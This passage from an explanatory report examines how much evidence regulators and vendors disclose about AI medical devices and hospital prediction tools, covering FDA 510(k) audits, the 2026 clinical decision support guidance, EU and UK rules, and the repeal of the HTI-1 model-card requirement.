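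TRIPOD+AI has no item specifically on leakage, though its questions about how authors divided the data and when they measured each input can reveal it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", in which authors must argue that each kind of leakage is absent. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader reporting standard for any science that uses machine learning. Filling in an info sheet may help honest authors notice their own mistakes. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify a completed sheet without rerunning the analysis, which requires data and code that most papers do not share.

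## What device regulators require and make public

Companies that don't publish papers can ignore TRIPOD+AI, but they must still comply with medical device law. Regulators can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, including material the company would never show competitors, but the public sees much less. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that when the FDA added 211 AI devices to its public list in July 2025, it released summaries of the evidence but left out most of what the companies had submitted. Some decision-support software needs no review, so there may not even be a summary.

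### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. It has three steps:

1. The company picks a "predicate", a similar device that is already legally on sale.
2. It compares the purpose and technology of the two devices.
3. If the FDA agrees that they are "substantially equivalent", it clears the new one.

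The company does not have to show independently that the device helps patients, and it may not need a clinical study. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of the 903 AI devices listed by August 2024 had taken this route. Another 22 had used the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Only two had gone through premarket approval, the stricter process that AvertD completed.

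Clearance by similarity makes sense for a minor update to a well-tested product, because a new trial would cost a lot and reveal little. But small differences can add up. Suppose the FDA accepts any device whose sensitivity is within two percentage points of its predicate's. If the first device has a sensitivity of 90% and each new one uses the last as its predicate, the fifth successor could have a sensitivity of 80% without failing any comparison. The original device may also have been quite different. About a third of cleared AI devices descend from devices without AI, according to Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Windecker and colleagues write that a company may even use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

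After clearance, the FDA posts a summary of the decision. Manufacturers often write this summary themselves, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Descriptions of the testing range from a few sentences to several pages.

The FDA also keeps a public list of AI devices, which had 1,430 entries with decisions up to the end of 2025. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the agency finds these devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries or by device classification codes. A product whose summary doesn't mention AI could therefore be missing from the list and from any audit based on it.

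### What the public summaries contain

Lin and colleagues read the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 and recorded what each one reported:

| Information | Share of summaries that gave it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Number of test sites | 18.4% |
| Demographics of participants | 4.5% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
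| AUROC | 6.2% |

Fewer than one in twenty summaries described the people on whom the company had tested the device. A hospital with many elderly or Black patients usually could not tell from the summary whether the study had included similar patients.

Some products on the list have no sensitivity to report, because they are scanners that use AI to improve their images and do not themselves diagnose anything. The share of diagnostic products with a published sensitivity is therefore probably higher than 24%. The missing sample sizes are still a problem, because sample size matters for any test on patients.

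Windecker and colleagues checked whether companies had done a clinical study of their devices. Of the 903 summaries, 55.9% reported one, 24.1% stated that there had been none, and the rest did not specify. About half of the summaries that reported a study did not describe its design. In an audit of bone and joint products, *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of devices had no clinical testing, similar to the 24.1% in Windecker's review.

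Disclosure has improved in some respects. Lin and colleagues found that 28.4% of devices cleared since 2021 had test data online, compared with 1.6% of earlier ones. Li and colleagues used a language model to read 1,227 summaries and found that the share mentioning tests at more than one site had risen from 20% to over 50%. The share describing a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time, stayed around 10%.

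Unlike these audits, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* shows how much companies disclose about their training data, although it covers only 14 products. It scored the public documentation for each one, including any scientific papers, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. Companies specified the inputs and outputs for all 14 products and summarized the method for seven. They stated where the training data came from for five products and when it had been collected for three. The products without scientific papers had the lowest scores.

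### The review of 1,357 devices

The most striking figures come from Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025:

| Stage of evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
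| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome centred on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to manage daily activities. Most of the other trials measured accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and about three-quarters of the 34 enrolled 500 people or fewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 as prospective, but they class four as retrospective in their breakdown.

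The search could have missed many trials. The team's software collected trial registration numbers from links on the FDA's summary pages, so it would have missed any trial those pages didn't link to. These would usually include trials that began after clearance and trials that the manufacturer had left out. The team also searched a database of medical papers for device names combined with terms such as "mortality", but this could miss a product that researchers had studied under an earlier name.

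Other audits suggest that the review did miss a good deal:

| Audit | Devices | Prospective studies found | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 | Read the FDA summaries |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53, including 12 randomized | Read the FDA summaries |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | About 120 | Had a language model read the summaries |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 | Followed links to trial registrations |

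The figure from Li and colleagues may be too high, since people disagreed with 18% of the "prospective" labels in one check. But the two teams that read the summaries themselves also found more prospective studies, even though they covered fewer devices. Probably many of these studies were never registered, or their summaries did not link to the registration.

The difference is larger for published papers. Lin and colleagues searched by device name and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the 691 devices they studied. The 2026 review's count of 12 includes only devices whose registered trials led to a paper, so some of the other 1,345 may also have published evidence.

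The count of three devices tested on patient outcomes is therefore a minimum. Even ten times as many would be only about 2% of the devices. Lin and colleagues also found patient outcomes in only three of the summaries they read. It seems safe to conclude that such evidence is rare.

Software that measures the size of an organ may need only an accuracy test, but software that changes who gets treatment should be backed by evidence that the change helps. The 2026 review did not compare AI devices with other devices, so it can't show that AI devices are more poorly tested.

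Abulibdeh and colleagues want companies to test devices on varied past data before clearance, then on at least 500 patients in real clinics, and finally in outcome trials with at least 2,000. They acknowledge that a company may have replaced the software by the time a long trial ends. They also propose registering every evaluation in advance, which would be much cheaper and would make unfavourable results harder to hide.

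### The FDA's advice on transparency

In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator agreed on ten guiding principles for developing machine-learning devices. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes these as an effort to promote safe and effective products. The three agencies added principles on transparency in June 2024. Under these principles, a company should communicate a device's purpose, development, performance and, where available, its logic to everyone who needs them, including patients and clinicians. It should also choose the right time and format, since a nurse looking at a screen may not see a warning in the manual.

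FDA staff laid the groundwork for the principles in Shick, Webber and colleagues (2024), *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*, they noted that few products came with an explanation of the algorithm that consumers could understand. The principles offer sensible advice but do not require companies to publish anything.

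In January 2025, the FDA issued a more detailed document on AI device software, a 67-page draft that is not yet final. It covers the product's whole life, from design to maintenance after sale. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the draft addresses data, risks and the user interface, and gives examples of what to submit. It also includes a sample model card, a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Including such cards in companies' public summaries would fill many of the gaps that the audits found.

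The FDA's guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The agency has put the final version on its "B-list", below its main priorities. Even a final version would contain only recommendations.

### When decision support is not a device

In December 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The software has to meet all four of these conditions:

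1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

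The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding. Software that examines mammograms fails the first condition because it analyzes images. Software that advises patients directly fails the third.

Much genomic software also fails the first condition. The FDA counts a DNA sequence, or a file listing a patient's variants, as a pattern, so a program that reads such a file and suggests approved drugs is a device. But if a doctor types in a single mutation from an FDA-authorized lung cancer test, a program that lists the matching drugs can be exempt. Its advice might be the same, but it can be treated differently because the authorized test has already turned the raw signal into a result.

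The FDA's examples of devices also include software that detects sepsis and alerts staff, because such software supports urgent decisions. The Epic Sepsis Model fits that description.

### A basis that clinicians can review

The fourth condition matters most for secret models, because it makes disclosure the price of avoiding FDA review. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the company give users:

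- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the information it needs about each patient, and how to obtain it;
- a plain-language account of how the company developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- the facts behind each recommendation, including any missing or unexpected data.

The requirement to describe a product applies "whether or not it is proprietary". The company has to describe only its general approach, so it can keep its code and weights secret.

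One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how much detail it expects. In the example, software suggests next steps after a woman's annual mammogram, using the radiologist's report and her records. The company discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. This does not meet the FDA's expectations because the company does not explain which information the software uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which factors most influenced the advice.

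The other example ranks approved depression drugs using a database of clinical studies. It fails because doctors can't read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient. (GeneSight also sorts depression drugs, but Myriad sells it as a laboratory-developed test, so the company has not had to meet this standard.)

Watson for Oncology would probably have failed too, because its recommendations came from its trainers' preferences, not the articles it showed. OpenEvidence's linked citations are better, but they do not show the doctor how the company tested the system, which the FDA also recommends explaining.

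The main weakness of the fourth condition is that only the software's users receive the information. A company that believes its software meets all four conditions can start selling it without asking the FDA or publishing a summary. Researchers could audit 1,357 authorized devices because the FDA lists them, but there is no equivalent list of exempt products.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with a new version on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did so without seeking public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

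The most important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency still holds that a specific diagnosis or treatment order fails the third condition. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the change as a relaxation of the 2022 position. For example, software can now estimate a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will still regulate the software if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours or adds genetic variants without an established connection to the diagnosis.

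The agency also now treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth condition rather than the third, because a clinician has no time to review the basis for the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists this among the main changes, but it makes little practical difference, since software that fails either condition is a device. The National Law Review spotted a passage in the first version of the revised guidance that still applied the old test, and the FDA deleted it in a corrected version on January 29.

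Another revision clarifies what counts as a pattern. A few blood pressure readings from separate visits generally do not count, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor do. Software that uses ordinary measurements from a patient's record therefore has a clearer route to exemption.

Lawyers disagree about how much all this amounts to. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) sees the FDA's actions that month as a significant shift. The second view takes in more than this guidance. On January 7, the agency also withdrew its separate advice on the clinical evaluation of medical software. (The corrected text of January 29 still lists that document among the policies the FDA intends to follow.)

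### Arguments over the exemption

Critics of the 2022 version argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote and had discouraged useful products. According to Covington, these critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. The rule on single recommendations was the easiest to attack. If a patient's records clearly point to one treatment, a program that has to list others may distract the doctor or make poor options look reasonable. Supporters of allowing single recommendations can also point out that the doctor still makes the decision and has to be able to see the reasons for the advice.

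The argument against the exemption is that doctors may not review those reasons. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. A user may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

A disclosure rule cannot guarantee that doctors catch a program's mistakes, because that also depends on how often they check its recommendations. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a doctor who checks a recommendation properly catches 80% of the mistakes. If doctors check every recommendation, 10 mistakes get through. If they check one in ten at random, 46 do, even though the program and the information that comes with it are the same. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test how people use their software, but does not require this.

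Doctors can also reject a program's correct result, as British screening panels did when they overruled Google's mammography system on women who had cancer. Giving doctors the final say prevents some of a program's errors but creates others, and only a study of doctors using the program can show which effect is larger.

The 2026 approach to single recommendations is reasonable for advice that a doctor can trace to a guideline. It is harder to defend for a complex model, because a description of the training data does not let a doctor check why the model recommended a particular drug for a patient. The guidance also mentions AI only as one possible method, so chatbot developers have to work out for themselves how the fourth condition applies to generated answers.

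### The European Union

A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the European Union. For most AI software, the manufacturer must first satisfy a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to assess devices. The notified body sees the technical documentation, which is usually not public.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, only manufacturers of implants and class III (highest-risk) devices must publish a summary of safety, performance and clinical evidence. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains that most AI devices therefore have no public summary. The same article reports that the EU's device database, EUDAMED, records whether a product is software but not whether it uses AI. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* notes that manufacturers must give users information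 about safety and performance. This information is more useful to a hospital that has bought the product than to a researcher without access to it.

Windecker and colleagues confirm that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices, so researchers cannot repeat the American audits there and have to look for published papers instead. One such search, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found peer-reviewed evidence of performance for 36 of 100 AI products with a CE mark. Only 18 of those 36 had evidence of a possible clinical benefit.

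The separate regulation on diagnostic tests requires more disclosure for genetics. It places human genetic tests in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and manufacturers of tests in the top two classes must write a summary for the public. A company selling a test like AvertD in Europe would therefore have to publish a summary, which is usually not required for software that reads X-rays.

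The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also tell the organizations that use it about its accuracy and limits, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. Most of this material goes to users and authorities. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but the duty to register covers a separate list of uses, such as hiring, and not medical devices as such. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for medical devices from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028.

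### The United Kingdom

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, helped write the voluntary joint principles on machine learning and transparency. Companies must register their devices with the agency, but its public register lists manufacturers and types of device, not test results. Great Britain still accepts products with a CE mark, so a British hospital may depend on a European notified body's assessment without being able to read it. The most useful public evidence has come from testing within the health service. For example, the published London comparison of eye-disease software includes accuracy figures of a kind that the British register and most FDA summaries lack.

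## The US model-card rule for health-record software and its repeal

Since the start of 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required companies that sell health-record software to explain the software's prediction tools to the hospitals that use them. Each tool needs a model card with 31 items of information, called source attributes. The rule applies whether or not the FDA treats the tool as a medical device, so it covers many products that have no public summary. On October 26, 2026, the agency that wrote the rule announced its repeal.

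### Why certification matters to hospitals

The agency is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Since 2010 it has run a program that certifies health-record software against criteria for security, data exchange and other functions. Participation is voluntary, but certification lets companies' software qualify for incentives in federal programs, according to Healthcare Dive. Medicare also pays less to hospitals that cannot show they use certified software.

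Few hospitals would buy an uncertified record system. Nearly all acute-care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, as do about three-quarters of office-based doctors, according to a California Department of Justice letter opposing the repeal (2026). By adding a condition to certification, ONC could influence tools such as the Epic Sepsis Model in nearly all of these hospitals.

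### What counted as a predictive tool

ONC finalized HTI-1 in December 2023. The rule covers technology that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training or example data" and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) points out that this definition applies regardless of the tool's purpose or level of risk. A model that predicts missed appointments can qualify, as can one that predicts sepsis. A reminder that follows a fixed guideline is not predictive under this definition because it was not trained on data.

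The 31 attributes fall into nine groups. The table shows what a company might enter for an invented sepsis tool:

| Group | Items | Entry for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Built and paid for by the record company; gives a sepsis score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | 4 | For adults on hospital wards; alerts nurses, who decide what to do |
| Warnings | 2 | Not for children; unreliable before the first blood count |
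| Training data | 4 | 300,000 stays at three hospitals; 78% of patients were white; uses age and sex but not race |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Developers compared error rates by race and sex |
| External validation | 4 | A university tested the tool at two other hospitals |
| Performance | 5 | AUROC of 0.86 at the training hospitals and 0.78 elsewhere; sensitivity 70% and specificity 85% elsewhere; no study of patients' outcomes |
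| Monitoring | 4 | The company checks accuracy every six months; no local results yet |
| Updates | 2 | Retrained every year; faults corrected within 30 days |

Before switching the tool on, a hospital committee could see from this card that the tool performed worse at hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The committee could also estimate how many false alarms to expect. If 2% of the hospital's ward patients develop sepsis, the tool would correctly flag 14 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 147, for a positive predictive value of about 9%. At test hospitals where 6% of patients had sepsis, that value would have been 23%.

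### What a completed card leaves out

The card would not include the tool's code, weights or patient-level data, so the committee could not rebuild the model or recalculate its results. HTI-1 does not specify which performance measures to report, so the company could give only the AUROC, which would not be enough for the committee to do the calculation above. The company could also mark external validation and studies of patients' outcomes as unavailable, so a tool that nobody had tested elsewhere could still have a compliant card.

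The rule requires developers to disclose which demographic facts, social circumstances and health assessments a tool uses, but not all of its inputs. A card for the first Epic Sepsis Model could therefore have omitted the model's use of antibiotic orders. No item specifically covers how the developers defined sepsis or when they stopped counting predictions, although both choices can greatly change a model's measured accuracy.

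These gaps limit how useful the cards are to outside evaluators. A hospital can already validate a sepsis tool on its own records, so the card mainly helps it decide whether to do so and which patients to include.

### Who could see the cards, and the duty to manage risk

The software has to show the cards to a limited set of users at each customer, but the company does not have to publish them. The rule therefore does not help researchers without access to a hospital's system. In February 2025, after the rule had taken effect, one team still got Epic's own accuracy figures for its newer sepsis model from a meeting with the company.

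HTI-1 also requires health-record companies to analyze and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supply, in areas such as validity, fairness, safety and privacy, and to set policies for the data those tools use. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), requires them to make a summary of these practices public. Epic's description of its software for local validation is one such summary. It describes how the company manages risk but does not show how well any particular model works.

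### Tools from outside vendors

Hospitals often run prediction tools that their record company didn't build. If the record company supplies such a tool as part of its certified software, it has to provide a card and manage the risks, as it does for its own tools. But if the hospital buys the tool separately or builds it, the record company only has to provide a place for the hospital to enter the attributes. An outside vendor has no duty under HTI-1 to supply them.

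ONC proposed requiring the software to indicate clearly when attributes from other parties were unavailable, but did not finalize that requirement, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A nurse could therefore see alerts from two sepsis tools on the same screen, one with a full model card and one without any, with no notice explaining the difference.

Health-record companies also complained that competitors selling similar AI did not face the same oversight. The complaint had merit, because whether a hospital learns how a tool was tested should not depend on which company sold it. But extending the duty to the other vendors would also have solved the problem.

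### Evidence on how hospitals used them

In its proposal to repeal the rule, ONC said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" one source attribute. It added that no published research showed model cards had improved how hospitals evaluate AI.

This is weaker than evidence that nobody used the cards. ONC made the proposal less than a year after companies had to comply, which left little time for anyone to study the cards and publish the results. Health-record companies could help settle whether people use the cards by counting how often users open each one and recording those users' jobs.

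California's evidence also leaves the question open, because the state's inquiry began more than two years before the cards were required. Attorney General Rob Bonta started asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they generally knew little about how vendors had built them. Providers also told his office that they needed clear information from software companies. These answers show that hospitals wanted the information the cards were meant to contain.

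Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency as important. People who join such a group probably care more about transparency than most, and their ratings don't show whether they open model cards.

Bonta conceded that some hospitals may struggle to use the model cards and warned that inadequate or misleading cards would be even harder to use. He argued that ONC should revise the requirement if the cards have these flaws. He did not cite an audit, so his letter does not show how common they are.

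### From proposal to repeal

ONC announced the repeal proposal, HTI-5, on December 22, 2025. It would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, which *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes as a significant retreat from the original plan. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC still removed the model cards and the risk-management duty, along with the requirement to keep reviewing them.

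The Federal Register published the final rule on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, except for three amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. Nonalgorithmic's essay on the repeal, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), gives December 28 as the end date for both the model-card and risk-management duties. Health-record software companies have to comply until then.

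### The agency's reasons

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for the final decision: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the December proposal, ONC had also argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information.

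ONC expects the wider cuts to help new companies enter the market and give hospitals more choice, according to its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). That is plausible for small firms, which have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of paperwork. But model cards can also help small firms, because a hospital that can compare two products has less reason to choose the better-known one.

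Officials estimate that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. This figure covers the whole rule, including all 14 criteria it removes, and is not the cost of the model cards. Pennic reports that it is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year from 2027 onward, forever, discounted at 7% a year:

$108.1 million / 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion.

Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025) reports an almost identical estimate of $1.53 billion for the proposal, although the proposal would have removed more than twice as many criteria. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what any one requirement costs.

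### The opponents' answer

A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers when it judged the cards. A nurse responding to an alert at night has no time to study training data, but the committees that buy software and monitor its safety do. They can ask for a card before a tool goes live and later compare the vendor's promises with the results. This is the best argument against removal, because it accepts that clinicians rarely open the cards and still gives a reason to keep them. It also suggests that ONC could have made a cheaper reform by dropping the bedside display and giving the cards to buyers.

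The American Hospital Association, whose members use the software, also disagreed with removing the cards, TechTarget reports. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software makers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. It did not mention model cards in its statement, so its support for the rule as a whole may not extend to their removal.

Bonta's letter gives an example of what hospitals might miss without such information. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Black patients often have less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores. If a model card had stated that the algorithm predicted cost, a buyer might have asked whether cost was a good measure of need, but proving the bias would still have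 required patients' records.

Other agencies cover only part of the problem. The FDA treats some sepsis software as a device, but many other prediction tools never come before the agency. The University of California San Francisco found that an algorithm for predicting missed appointments led to more double-booking for poor and marginalized patients. A scheduling tool like that is not a medical device, but it can make it harder for a patient to see a doctor.

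The discrimination rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, covers more tools but puts the duty on the hospital, which must make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools that use information such as race, sex, age or disability. Hospitals can find out from the model cards which tools use such information, but after December 28 the certification program will no longer require the record company to supply those details.

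### Purchase contracts

Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy software. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring an updated set whenever the vendor changes the model. Health-record companies should have much of this information ready, because HTI-1 required them to compile it. When the repeal was only a proposal, Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised these companies to keep what they had built rather than remove it in anticipation of the change.

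A hospital can ask for more in a contract than HTI-1 required. It could require the vendor to state its definition of sepsis, list every input, supply past scores for local testing and allow the hospital to publish the results. It could also apply these terms to outside vendors, which the federal rule did not do. But a small hospital has little bargaining power over a company whose record system it already uses, because switching is expensive and disruptive. Large hospital systems with their own data scientists need the vendor's help least, but they are likely to get the best terms.

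Contracts also tend to keep information private, even when the buyer is a government agency. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors in the pilot's first three months without telling the public. The records were released only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

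Those records also show why hospitals should track what their staff do with a tool's output. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, which rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A private hospital could calculate the same figure for its own tools if it kept the records, but public-records laws usually would not let outsiders see them.

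### Voluntary cards, accreditation and state law

The Coalition for Health AI has deployed its own model card in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, according to the California letter. With a common format, hospitals don't each have to write their own questions, and vendors can reuse their answers. But a vendor with poor results can decline to fill in a card, so buyers would have to treat a missing card as a reason to choose another product.

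Accreditation could add some pressure. In September 2025, the Coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up governance for AI, assess tools for risk and bias, and monitor them once in use. Hospitals would need information from vendors to do this well. But the guidance was voluntary, and accreditors inspect hospitals, so they can influence software companies only through their customers.

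State law mostly addresses what hospitals and insurers do with AI. Bonta warned in an early 2025 advisory that existing California law could prohibit some uses, such as denying insurance claims in ways that override doctors' judgement about necessary treatment. A hospital could break such a law by using a tool it does not understand, so it has another reason to demand a model card, but the advisory does not entitle it to one.

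States can also act against vendors that mislead their customers. In September 2024, Texas settled with a health AI company it had accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products. Such a case requires a specific claim to test, and companies that no longer have to fill in model cards may put fewer claims in writing.
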